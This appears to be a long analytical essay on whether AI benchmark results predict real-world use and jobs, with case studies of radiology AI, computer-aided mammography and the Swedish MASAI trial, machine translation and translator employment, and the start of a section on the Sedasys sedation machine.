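General-purpose AI models did badly on hard cases until very recently. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 50 difficult scans, which two experienced radiologists chose from cases contributed by radiologists at several institutions. Each scan had a single clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83%, and four trainees averaged 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1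 scored 1%.

The gap narrowed quickly. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025) reported that Google's new model scored 51% on the same 50 cases through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs with more time to reason. In 2026 the team released a second version of the exam with 200 cases and tested 16 models on it. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the models with the highest raw accuracy had almost caught up with the radiologists.

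The new test also scored confidence, and there the radiologists led clearly, with 988.7 points out of 2,000 against 758 for the best model, Claude Fable 5. A correct answer given with high confidence earns full marks, a wrong one given with high confidence loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Two readers who could each get 120 of the 200 cases right can therefore score very differently. If one answers everything with full confidence, she gains 1,200 points and loses 800, for a total of 400. If the other answers the same 120 with full confidence and says "I don't know" to the remaining 80, he scores 1,200. The second reader is far more useful to a hospital, because somebody has to check all 200 of the first reader's answers but only the 80 cases the second left unanswered. The 2025 version of the test didn't measure whether readers knew which cases they couldn't answer.

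RadLE probably understates how well the models perform in everyday work, because its cases are deliberately hard. *ClinEdge* (2026), which tested seven commercial systems on 32 unusual real cases, has the same limitation. Developers who test on clean, typical images overstate everyday performance.

DAMO RADAR, published in *Science* in September 2026, comes much closer to a radiologist's ordinary task. Researchers at Alibaba and a Zhejiang University hospital built it to look for 146 conditions in 18 organs on a single abdominal CT scan. The model learned by matching scans to the reports doctors had already written, which spared the researchers most of the work of labelling images disease by disease. According to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), 26 radiologists from 14 institutions read the scans of 300 patients, and on average the model outperformed 23 of them.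 The other three, all senior doctors, did slightly better than the model.

DAMO RADAR also seems to perform almost as well at outside hospitals. Its average AUC was 0.913 on nearly 40,000 routine examinations. (The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who has a condition higher than a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.) At eight outside hospitals the average was about 0.895, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), an excitable article on a Chinese technology site. The comparison isn't exact, because each of those hospitals had data on only 68 to 136 of the conditions. 夏 (2026) notes in *AI医生的“全科时代”来了* that the model works on scans taken with contrast dye and isn't yet suitable for screening large numbers of people without symptoms.

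When radiologists used the model's prompts, they found about 10% more of the disease present and spent 30.7% less time on each case. If reading takes 36% of their day, this saves 11% of the day, enough to handle about 12% more scans. If reading takes 80%, they could handle about a third more. Both estimates depend on the model helping as much with every kind of scan as it did with abdominal CT.

Some hospitals may not want the time saving. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the Zhejiang hospital, worries that junior doctors write reports of nearly senior quality with the AI and slip back to junior level without it. Xiao would rather have doctors read each scan alone first, then compare their findings with the machine's. That should benefit both patients and trainees, but the doctor still does all the reading.

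Passing an exam is also easier than writing a good report. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the imaging company Harrison.ai, the only one tested to reach the pass standard on a simulated part of the British radiologists' exam. Its predecessor scored 86% on a mock version of another part, which only 40 to 59% of human candidates pass at the first attempt. In 2025 Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, and the American College of Radiology asked 113 people to judge draft reports on 117 cases. They rated the predecessor's reports clinically acceptable 65.4% of the time, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports.

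Radiologists also have to use software to view and mark scans, and *ABRA* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do the same. When the testers supplied the details of a lesion, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered them almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 and 1.00 out of 1. When the models had to find the lesion themselves, they scored 0.03 and 0.02.

Hardly any of this is *field evidence*, meaning results measured where the work is done. Even Neuro-VL, which beat GPT-5.4 by an average of 15.9 percentage points, was scored against an answer key drawn largely from radiologists' own reports and existing expert labels, so the result can't show whether it reads scans better than they do. A July 2026 review, summarised in AlphaGalileo's *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test*, concluded that the evidence for such models still comes mostly from public benchmarks, old records and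 controlled settings.

### What hospitals could buy, and what they did with it

Most of the models with the best scores are not on sale. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, had cleared about 1,400 AI devices, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. All but a few are for *assistive use*, in which a person reviews and signs each result, rather than *autonomous use*, in which nobody does.

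Regulators are only starting to clear the broader models. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray tool from DeepHealth, but only to assist doctors. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes it as one of the first to grow out of a foundation model, a large model that developers train broadly and then adapt to particular jobs. In June the agency gave its "breakthrough" designation to an Aidoc tool that drafts chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026). The designation can speed up a review but doesn't allow the company to sell the product. No regulator has cleared either Harrison.ai model for patient care.

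Use of the older products has been modest. A 2024 investigation estimated that 48% of American radiologists used AI at all. Issue Number One, a journalism-school site at the City University of New York, reports that around 30% used it in their routine work in 2025. The figures measure different things, so they don't show a decline. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun to pilot or deploy AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

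Radiologists who use these tools complain mostly about having to check the output. Andrew Moriarity, who runs a radiology practice in Michigan and calls himself an AI optimist, says the software adds work because somebody has to verify what it produces. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Imaging Technology News that detection tools can slow down radiologists, who have to track down every finding and decide which are real.

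Langlotz also gives a reason to keep the radiologist even when the machine scores higher. Suppose a model finds 95% of lung nodules and a radiologist finds 90%. The two tend to miss different nodules. If their misses were unrelated, the radiologist would catch nine-tenths of what the model missed, and together they would find 99.5%. Without the radiologist, 4.5 more nodules in every hundred would be missed. The real difference is probably smaller, since some nodules are hard for everyone to see and doctors don't always use a machine's advice well, but a test that scores the model and the radiologist separately doesn't measure it.

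### Did demand for scans simply grow?

Radiologists may have kept their jobs because doctors keep ordering more scans, a reason that has little to do with the quality of the machines. Something similar happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT within a year of the switch, and no radiologists were laid off.

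Faster reading seems to have created some of the extra demand. After the switch to digital images, the median time for an X-ray report to reach patients whom an emergency department had already sent home fell from 76 hours to 38. In the United States, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Doctor visits didn't rise as much, so each visit led to more scans. Doctors also began to routinely order whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional cases, for injured patients. Scanners got faster over the same period, so digital images can't explain the whole increase.

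Whether such a boom creates or destroys jobs depends on whether scans grow faster than radiologists' productivity. If American radiologists had sped up as much as those in Vancouver, a 60% rise in X-rays would have required 26% more radiologist time (1.60 ÷ 1.27), and a 60% rise in CT scans 19% less (1.60 ÷ 1.98). The 60% figure covers all imaging, so the net effect depends on which scans grew most. The record is consistent with demand having kept up with productivity, but it doesn't show that demand always will.

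Demand is now growing for reasons unconnected with AI. Older people have at least twice as many scans as everyone else, and the baby boomers are past 65. Emergency doctors order scans partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In Britain, demand for imaging grew by 8% in 2024 while the number of radiologists grew by only 4.7%, according to Royal College of Radiologists figures cited by Mall and colleagues. Even if British radiologists got the 12% boost suggested by the DAMO RADAR test, demand growing at 8% a year would absorb it in about a year and a half.

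Rising demand is a good explanation for full employment and high pay, and I[...]

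## Did computer-aided mammography live up to its trials?

Hospitals have made modest use of many image-reading tools that did well on tests, but American clinics quickly adopted a tool called *computer-aided detection* for mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Within about ten years of its approval, they were using it on roughly three-quarters of screening mammograms. Later studies of ordinary practice found that it hardly helped, so fast adoption doesn't prove that a tool is good.

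Computer-aided detection is pattern-recognition software, developed in the 1990s, that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. The radiologist reads the images first, then looks at the marks and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests (a *recall*). The marks were meant to catch cancers that a tired or hurried radiologist had overlooked.

### Promising trials

The early results were good. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, describes a study from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and the software could have prevented 77% of those misses. It also covers Freer and Ulissey's 2001 trial of 12,860 women at a community breast centre. Radiologists found 41 of 49 cancers on their own, and the software's marks led them to the other eight, a gain of 19.5%. Recalls rose only from 6.5% to 7.7%.

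That trial had a weakness. Each radiologist read every mammogram first without the software's marks and then with them, so the second reading could add to the cancers detected but could hardly remove any. If radiologists read less carefully the first time because they knew they would see the marks next, the trial would have credited the software with some cancers they would otherwise have found themselves.

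Other researchers used prepared sets of images. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that were found only after an earlier mammogram had seemed normal. They caught 42.1% of the cancers with the software and 32.2% without it. All 19 also recalled more healthy women with it, raising the overall rate from 16.9% to 23.9%.

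### Seven dollars a mammogram

The FDA approved the software in 1998, but in 2001 clinics used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the US government's insurance program for older people, started paying extra for it that year and raised the payment in 2002. By 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, and Mousa reports 74% for the whole country in 2010.

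Medicare paid about $7 more for a mammogram read with the software, and many private insurers paid over $20 more. A clinic that read 10,000 Medicare mammograms a year would have earned about $70,000 extra. For the clinic, this money works like P in the adoption condition, although it came from the insurer and not from cheaper work. A clinic could therefore profit even if the software did nothing for patients. The payment probably wasn't the only reason the software spread, because the switch from film to digital mammograms also made it easier to install.

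*Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* cites a survey in which 74% of radiologists thought a second human reader improved cancer detection, while only 55% thought the software did. American clinics nevertheless adopted the software, which brought in a fee, and cut back on second readings, which took up radiologists' time.

### What happened in the clinics

To see how the software worked in ordinary practice, researchers collected 429,345 screening mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 clinics in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington. They then used cancer registries to check which of the women had a breast cancer diagnosis within a year. Seven of the clinics installed the software during the study, with these results:

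| At the seven clinics | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled, per 1,000 mammograms | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies, per 1,000 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers detected, per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Share of cancers that radiologists flagged | 80.4% | 84.0% |

Biopsies rose by 20%, but the number of cancers detected barely changed. The share of cancers flagged rose, but only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram read with the software, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Even if it was real, by the study's estimate clinics would have to recall 157 more women and perform 15 more biopsies to find one more cancer.

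These clinics had chosen to buy the software and had used it for only 18 months on average, so the study may exaggerate the harm. A follow-up with 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found a much smaller rise in recalls, from 8.4% to 8.9%, but no improvement in the share of cancers caught.

The largest comparison of digital mammograms read with and without the software covered 625,625 examinations of 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way, and recalled women at about the same rate. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software didn't change the results, so inexperience can't explain the lack of benefit. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways caught 83.3% of cancers with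 the software and 89.6% without it. The software may have made them miss more cancers, or they may have used it on harder cases.

The software did better as a substitute for a second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reported a British trial of 31,057 women in which one reader with the software found about as many cancers as two readers without it, but recalled slightly more women. But a later British analysis found that equipment, training and extra follow-up tests cost more than the clinics saved on reading. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018, twenty years after the FDA approved it.

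### Why the trials misled

Test sets contain a far higher proportion of cancers than screening does. In the 120-case test, the software made 340 marks and correctly marked the cancer in 16 cases, so about one mark in twenty identified a cancer. In screening, only around five women in 1,000 have cancer, and the software makes two to four marks on each woman's images. Only one mark in several hundred then identifies a cancer, which gives radiologists good reason to start ignoring the marks.

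Radiologists also read films differently when a patient's health is at stake. Mousa describes a study of 27 radiologists that found essentially no correlation between their accuracy on a test set and their accuracy on real screening films. A trial in which radiologists improve on test films is therefore weak evidence that they will improve at work.

The software can also make readers less careful. A radiologist who sees no mark may take its absence as a sign that the image is clean, a form of *automation bias*. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They used 60 cases, 30 of which had cancer, and chose them so that the software failed to mark 20 of the 30 cancers. Twenty readers with the software's marks caught 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were simply too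 hard, the researchers gave them to 19 other readers without the marks, who caught 68%. The gap was widest for the cancers that the software had missed.

This was a laboratory exercise, though Mousa calls it a clinical trial and uses it to argue that doctors defer to software more in clinics than in the laboratory. It shows that over-reliance can appear in a test too, provided the software makes enough mistakes. The earlier British trial whose design it copied had only about 16 such mistakes among its 60 cancers. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to clinics, because the software in the exercise missed two-thirds of cancers, far more than the real product did. The researchers also could not assign readers to the two groups at random, but the group with the marks included more radiologists (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19), which should if anything have helped it.

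*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed that earlier trial, in which 50 readers had each seen 180 cases both with and without the software. The original analysis had found no significant effect on average. In the reanalysis, the 44 weaker readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers with the software, while the six best readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the hard ones. Six readers is a small group, and the researchers chose the dividing line between strong and weak readers after seeing the data. Still, an average that shows no significant effect can hide a loss among the best readers.

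A made-up example shows how losses can cancel out the gains from the software. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 85 of 100 cancers: 68 of the 80 that the software marks and 17 of the 20 that it doesn't. If she reads as carefully with the software as without it, the marks can only help her. But suppose that with the software she finds 76 of the marked cancers and only 9 of the unmarked ones, which is still 85 in total. A test of how many cancers the software marks would give it a score of 80% and would not measure the loss.

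### The Swedish trial

Newer AI systems learn to recognize cancer from very large collections of mammograms, and researchers have tested them much more thoroughly. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a trial at four screening sites in southwest Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to that standard reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

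*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the work involved. The last row of the table comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which summarises the final results.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
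| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists working with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the small rise in recalls could be due to chance. The trial had to be this large because few women who come for screening have cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the gain in cancers found had narrowly missed statistical significance after the first 80,033 women.

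Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. These tend to be aggressive, and a better screening method should leave fewer of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a fall of 12%. The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a 35% fall and an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a result up to 20% worse than standard screening, so AI passed, but the trial didn't show that it prevents interval cancers. The university's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the women in the trial, but the statistics don't establish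 that the same would hold for other women.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would presumably have turned up at the next screening, so AI brought their treatment forward, and some might never have needed treatment. Of the 76, 23 were *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. The other 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, the stage at which screening is meant to catch them.

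MASAI's validity does not depend on radiologists using AI wisely, because if they relax when the software marks nothing, the cancers they miss as a result show up among the interval cancers. The computer-aided detection trials with the best results had no way to count these missed cancers. MASAI's main limitation is that it tested one company's product in one region of Sweden, and its final results came out more than four years after the first woman took part.

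### A field study in Germany

A German study covered far more women, but without random assignment. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled slightly fewer women when they used it.

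The raw figures were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the reported gain comes from the adjustment. The AI tagged some examinations as normal in the radiologists' work list, and some radiologists read those in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This left more of the cancers in the comparison group and made AI look worse than it was. The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to examinations that could easily have been read with either software. Their reasoning is sound, and their checks gave similar results. The team included staff of Vara, the company that makes the AI software. In situ cancers accounted for most of the gain, and the study had no interval-cancer figures yet.

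To avoid the old problem with prompts, the software shows its warning only after a radiologist has judged an examination normal, so the absence of a warning can't influence the first reading. Radiologists changed their minds after some of its 2,233 warnings and found 204 cancers as a result. The "normal" tags could still make them careless, though they found 20 cancers in examinations with that tag. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers detected than the comparison group, with 56.7% fewer readings. Clinics would need legal permission to leave those examinations unread.

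### Who has taken it up

Many Swedish regions have started to use AI in screening, according to Lund University. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, says clinics mostly just have to connect the software to their existing computer systems. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that some Danish programmes use it too, and that a staff shortage was the main reason in both countries. Where two radiologists read each mammogram, AI can free one of them, but much American screening already relies on a single reader, so AI would save far less work there.

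Other countries are moving more slowly. In November 2026 England launched a three-year, £10 million trial of nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Ireland's health service was still "exploring" AI in October, partly to address a shortage of radiographers, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026). Radiographers mainly take the images, so software that reads them would do little to ease that shortage.

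After the experience with computer-aided detection, a country can reasonably want results from its own clinics before it pays for AI. But if the Swedish gain of 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women held elsewhere, then while the country waited, radiologists would miss about 1,400 cancers per million women screened that they could have found at that screening with AI. Some, but not all, of these cancers would be harmless.

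## Why did translators keep working for years, and what changed?

Translators faced cheap automated competition long before radiologists did. Google launched a free translation service in 2006, released it as a phone app in 2010 and moved it to neural networks in 2016, which made the output noticeably more fluent. In March 2018, Microsoft researchers Hassan, Aue and colleagues reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Yet more translators and interpreters were working in the United States in 2023 than in 2016.

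### What Microsoft tested

Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for machine translations and their scores for human ones. They hired bilingual crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and showed them one Chinese sentence at a time with an English translation. The workers rated how accurately the English conveyed the meaning, on a slider from 0 to 100.

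| Source of the translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| Professional translators working from scratch | 68.5 |
| People correcting Google Translate's output | 67.3 |
| The field's existing human reference translation | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translation service | 56.0 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

The researchers repeated the test on other samples of sentences, got the same result, and planted bad translations to catch raters who weren't paying attention. They also warned that the finding might not hold for other languages or subjects.

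Even so, the winning system combined nine models, and the system the public could use scored 13 points lower. The human translations also varied in quality. The reference translation that researchers had been using as an answer key scored well below the machine, and Hassan and colleagues suspected that the crowd workers who often write such references rely on online translation tools.

### Whole articles instead of single sentences

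Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, ran a new test on the same human and machine translations. They showed the two versions side by side to professional translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience. Four judged which version better expressed the meaning of the Chinese. Another four judged which was better English, without seeing the Chinese. Each group rated both single sentences and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. The table leaves out ties.

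| | Preferred the human | Preferred the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| English, single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| English, whole articles | 99 | 44 |

When the translators judged the meaning of single sentences, they slightly preferred the machine version, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. This agrees with Microsoft's result. When they read whole articles, they preferred the human version.

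Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately. One six-sentence article described a new app, which the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of those sentences has little reason to object to the name, but somebody reading the whole article would think it described three apps.

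The professionals preferred the human's English even in single sentences, by 106 to 66, so context is only part of the explanation. Microsoft had asked its raters only about meaning. Its test left out consistency from one sentence to the next and how well the prose reads, and readers of a news article care about both.

The re-evaluation had only eight raters, and they often disagreed with one another. Their agreement scores ran from 0.13 to 0.32, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. But Microsoft's claim had other problems. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), a separate re-examination, found a number of faults in the test data with help from native speakers of both languages. Läubli and colleagues also dropped the articles originally written in English, since comparing a machine's translation with an English original isn't a fair test of translators.

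This is an unusually clean case of an unmeasured quality. Somebody named it, measured it and showed that it reversed the result on meaning.

### Where machine translation stands now

Language models can take in a whole document, so they have partly fixed the fault that Läubli and colleagues found. Ordinary tests are now nearly useless for telling strong systems apart. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical English-to-Czech passage from this year's main evaluation, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100 and the human translator 90.

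Zouhar and colleagues therefore collected cases that machines get wrong. Contributors submitted a difficult text, a correct translation and one or more rules that any good translation must satisfy. The organisers accepted a submission only if at least eight of ten machine translations broke a rule. One example is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, is feminine, and all the leading systems used it although these nurses are clearly men.

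Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 29 models, passing between 37% and 44% of the 911 examples used for scoring, depending on which model checked the answers. Google Translate passed between 1% and 4%. These figures are a poor guide to everyday translation quality, since the examples were chosen because machines fail on them.

Two follow-up tests are more informative. In one, 22 people fluent in both languages rated a sample of the translations. They gave the human versions 81 out of 100 and Gemini's 77 before reading the rules, and 91 and 68 afterward. So even on texts chosen to be hard for machines, bilingual readers noticed only a small difference until they learned what to look for.

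In the other test, the researchers showed the models the rules before translation, and the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. When the models had to write their own rules first, it reached only 13%. The models could write the correct Czech sentence once they were told that the nurses' sex mattered, but they lacked a translator's ability to anticipate what might go wrong in a particular text.

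Clients and translators describe similar gaps. In Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs* (2024), Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, told NPR that people still translated every button in the app because a mistake there was too costly, and that AI couldn't keep up the company's playful tone. Barbara Leon, who translates legal documents in Spain, says in Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* that ChatGPT would translate the legal arrangement called a trust as *confianza*, which means confidence in somebody. Spanish has 20 or 30 ways to render the legal idea, and the right one depends on the law in both countries. Some of her documents also go to courts and agencies that require an expert human translator to sign them off.

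Both accounts are a few years old, and the models have improved since, but the requirement for a signature doesn't depend on how good the models are.

### How a worse product took the routine work

Machine translation didn't need to match translators' quality to take their work. For many texts it only had to be good enough for its price, which is close to nothing. Zouhar and colleagues paid an average of 20 cents to translate a thousand examples of about 20 words each, or roughly a cent per thousand words.

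In a middle option called *machine translation post-editing*, software writes the draft and a person corrects it. Understanding AI reported in 2023 that this typically cost about 60% as much as a conventional translation.

In a made-up example, a professional charges $100 for a thousand words, an editor charges $60 and the machine costs one cent. A serious mistake survives in 0.5% of the professional's texts, 1% of the edited ones and 5% of the machine's. The table adds the price to the average cost of mistakes to show how customers would choose among the three.

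| Cost of one serious mistake | Machine alone | Machine and editor | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 (a product listing) | $10 | $62 | $101 |
| $3,000 (an instruction manual) | $150 | $90 | $115 |
| $50,000 (a contract) | $2,500 | $560 | $350 |

The translator is the most accurate choice in every row but the cheapest only for the contract. If the machine's error rate fell from 5% to 2%, its cost for the manual would drop to $60 and the editor would lose that job as well. The translator would keep the contract, because the machine would still cost $1,000.

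Many customers for the cheapest option had never bought translation before. Organisations produce billions of documents a year and translate a tiny fraction of them, so the alternative to a poor translation was often no translation. Early machine translation could therefore spread widely without taking much work from translators. Cheaper edited translation also led clients to order more, and the market research firm CSA estimates that worldwide revenue from language services grew 23% after inflation between 2012 and 2022.

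Translators got less of the benefit. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* describes Petr Čermoch, who translates subtitles from English into Czech. A big agency cut its offer from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. At that rate, a translator has to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. Another translator, who works between Spanish, English and Estonian, said agencies in her field had cut rates per word by about half.

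Editing is probably not that much faster. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the newspaper that checking a machine's draft properly is two or three times harder than translating, because you have to examine two texts at once. Agencies have in effect passed this work on to the editor. A translator who commented on the Understanding AI article added that better software makes checking harder, since its mistakes look more plausible. The raters' failure to notice Gemini's errors until they read the rules is some evidence for that.

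Many experienced translators now refuse post-editing, and less skilled people are taking it on. Some companies have stopped paying for an editor at all.

### Counting the translators

Michigan Public reports that American jobs for translators and interpreters grew by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018, largely because of globalisation. People usually quote this figure to show that machine translation did no harm. The official count has gone up and down since then, and the years are harder to compare because the government changed its methods after 2018. The count was 69,400 in 2021, according to Understanding AI. The table combines the current edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* with earlier editions as reported by the trade publication Slator.

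| | 2016 | 2023–24 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 68,200 | 78,300 (2023) | 73,900 |
| Median pay | $46,120 | $59,940 (2024) | $60,170 |
| Median pay, all occupations | $37,040 | $49,500 (2024) | $50,980 |
| Translators' pay advantage | 25% | 21% | 18% |

Translators' median pay rose by 0.4% in the latest year, while the median for all occupations rose by 3%. The Financial Times reports that typical wages for translators are now below the whole-economy average. Both can be true, because a few very high earners pull an average well above the median.

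The number of jobs fell by 4,400 between 2023 and 2025, and the self-employed seem to account for nearly all of the fall. Slator reports that they held 32% of the jobs in 2023 and 28% in 2025. By that measure, their number fell from about 25,100 to 20,700, while the number of employees hardly changed, at about 53,200. This is a rough calculation, because the percentages are rounded and the Bureau's methods can change between editions. But it fits the decline in freelance work elsewhere. The Financial Times reports that new translation projects advertised on the main online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch.

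All these counts include interpreters, who work with speech or sign language in places such as hospitals and courts. Demand for interpreters is still growing, particularly for sign language on video calls, so employment among people who translate text has probably fallen more steeply than the totals show. Other surveys also differ on the size of the decline. The Financial Times finds that the occupation's share of American employment has dropped almost 20% from its peak, while Data USA's *Interpreters and translators* shows a workforce of about 82,000 in both 2018 and 2024.

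### Fewer jobs than there would have been

As with bank tellers, a growing headcount can hide displacement. Llanos-Paredes and Frey looked for this by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became an app in 2010. They found that translator employment did worse where people showed more interest in Google Translate.

A city whose export firms are in trouble might lose translators and also turn to free software, which would make the software look like the cause. To address this, Llanos-Paredes and Frey used an *instrumental variable*, something that affects how much people use the tool but affects the number of translators only through that use. They also ran placebo tests, repeating the calculation where they should find no effect if their explanation was right. Both supported the result.

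Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports a 0.71% drop in translator job growth for a slight rise in machine translation use. Frey, in *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills*, estimates that about 28,000 jobs in total were never created between 2010 and 2023. The Bureau's count rose from 58,400 to 78,300 over those years. If the two figures are comparable, the occupation grew by 34% when it might have grown by 82%. I would not rely heavily on the exact number, since it uses interest in a product as a proxy for use, but even half the effect would be large.

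The OECD's *Not lost in translation* tracked online job adverts for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019, and Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) concluded from its data that translation apps hadn't cut the number of adverts. This is compatible with Frey's estimate, which concerns growth that didn't happen.

*Does AI Replace Labor (yet) ?* compares translation jobs on a freelancing platform between languages that Google's neural system covered and those it didn't. The number of jobs dropped considerably for the covered languages, and standardised work declined more than creative work. This happened around the time of Microsoft's parity claim, when professionals reading whole articles could still tell the difference.

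The evidence for Europe and Canada comes mostly from surveys of translators, who have a stake in the answers. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025 and found many of the same problems as earlier surveys in Britain, France, Belgium and Switzerland. Respondents commonly reported losing work and moving from translation to post-editing, and 29% were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI. Only 175 of roughly 2,750 members finished the questionnaire, and unhappy translators may have been more likely to reply. Nearly half of those who gave their experience had worked for more than twenty years, so many would be nearing retirement anyway.

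### A delay of different lengths

Machine translation was worse than human translation, but this protected translators for longer on some texts than on others. Google Translate was slowing the growth of translation jobs in the early 2010s, years before anybody could plausibly claim that machines matched human translators, because many customers didn't need that level of quality. Neural translation then took standardised freelance work from about 2016. The official count of translation jobs has both risen and fallen since Microsoft's announcement, and in 2025 it was still above its 2016 level.

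In 2017 the Bureau's forecasters projected 80,300 jobs by 2026, but there were 73,900 in 2025. They now expect 75,400 by 2035, reasoning that computers can't yet match human translators in most cases. That may be true, but product listings and subtitles went to machine translation anyway.

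## Why did hospitals not buy a cheaper sedation machine?

Machine translation took work from translators while it was still worse than they were. By contrast, few hospitals adopted Sedasys, a machine that Johnson & Johnson built to sedate patients during colonoscopies, although it did well in a trial of 1,000 patients and cost a fraction of what an anaesthesiologist charges. Americans have about 14 million colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a flexible camera, each year. The FDA rejected Sedasys in 2010 but approved it in 2013, and Johnson & Johnson launched it in autumn 2014. Only four American hospitals were using it in May 2015, according to Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015). The company withdrew it in March 2016.

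### How the machine worked

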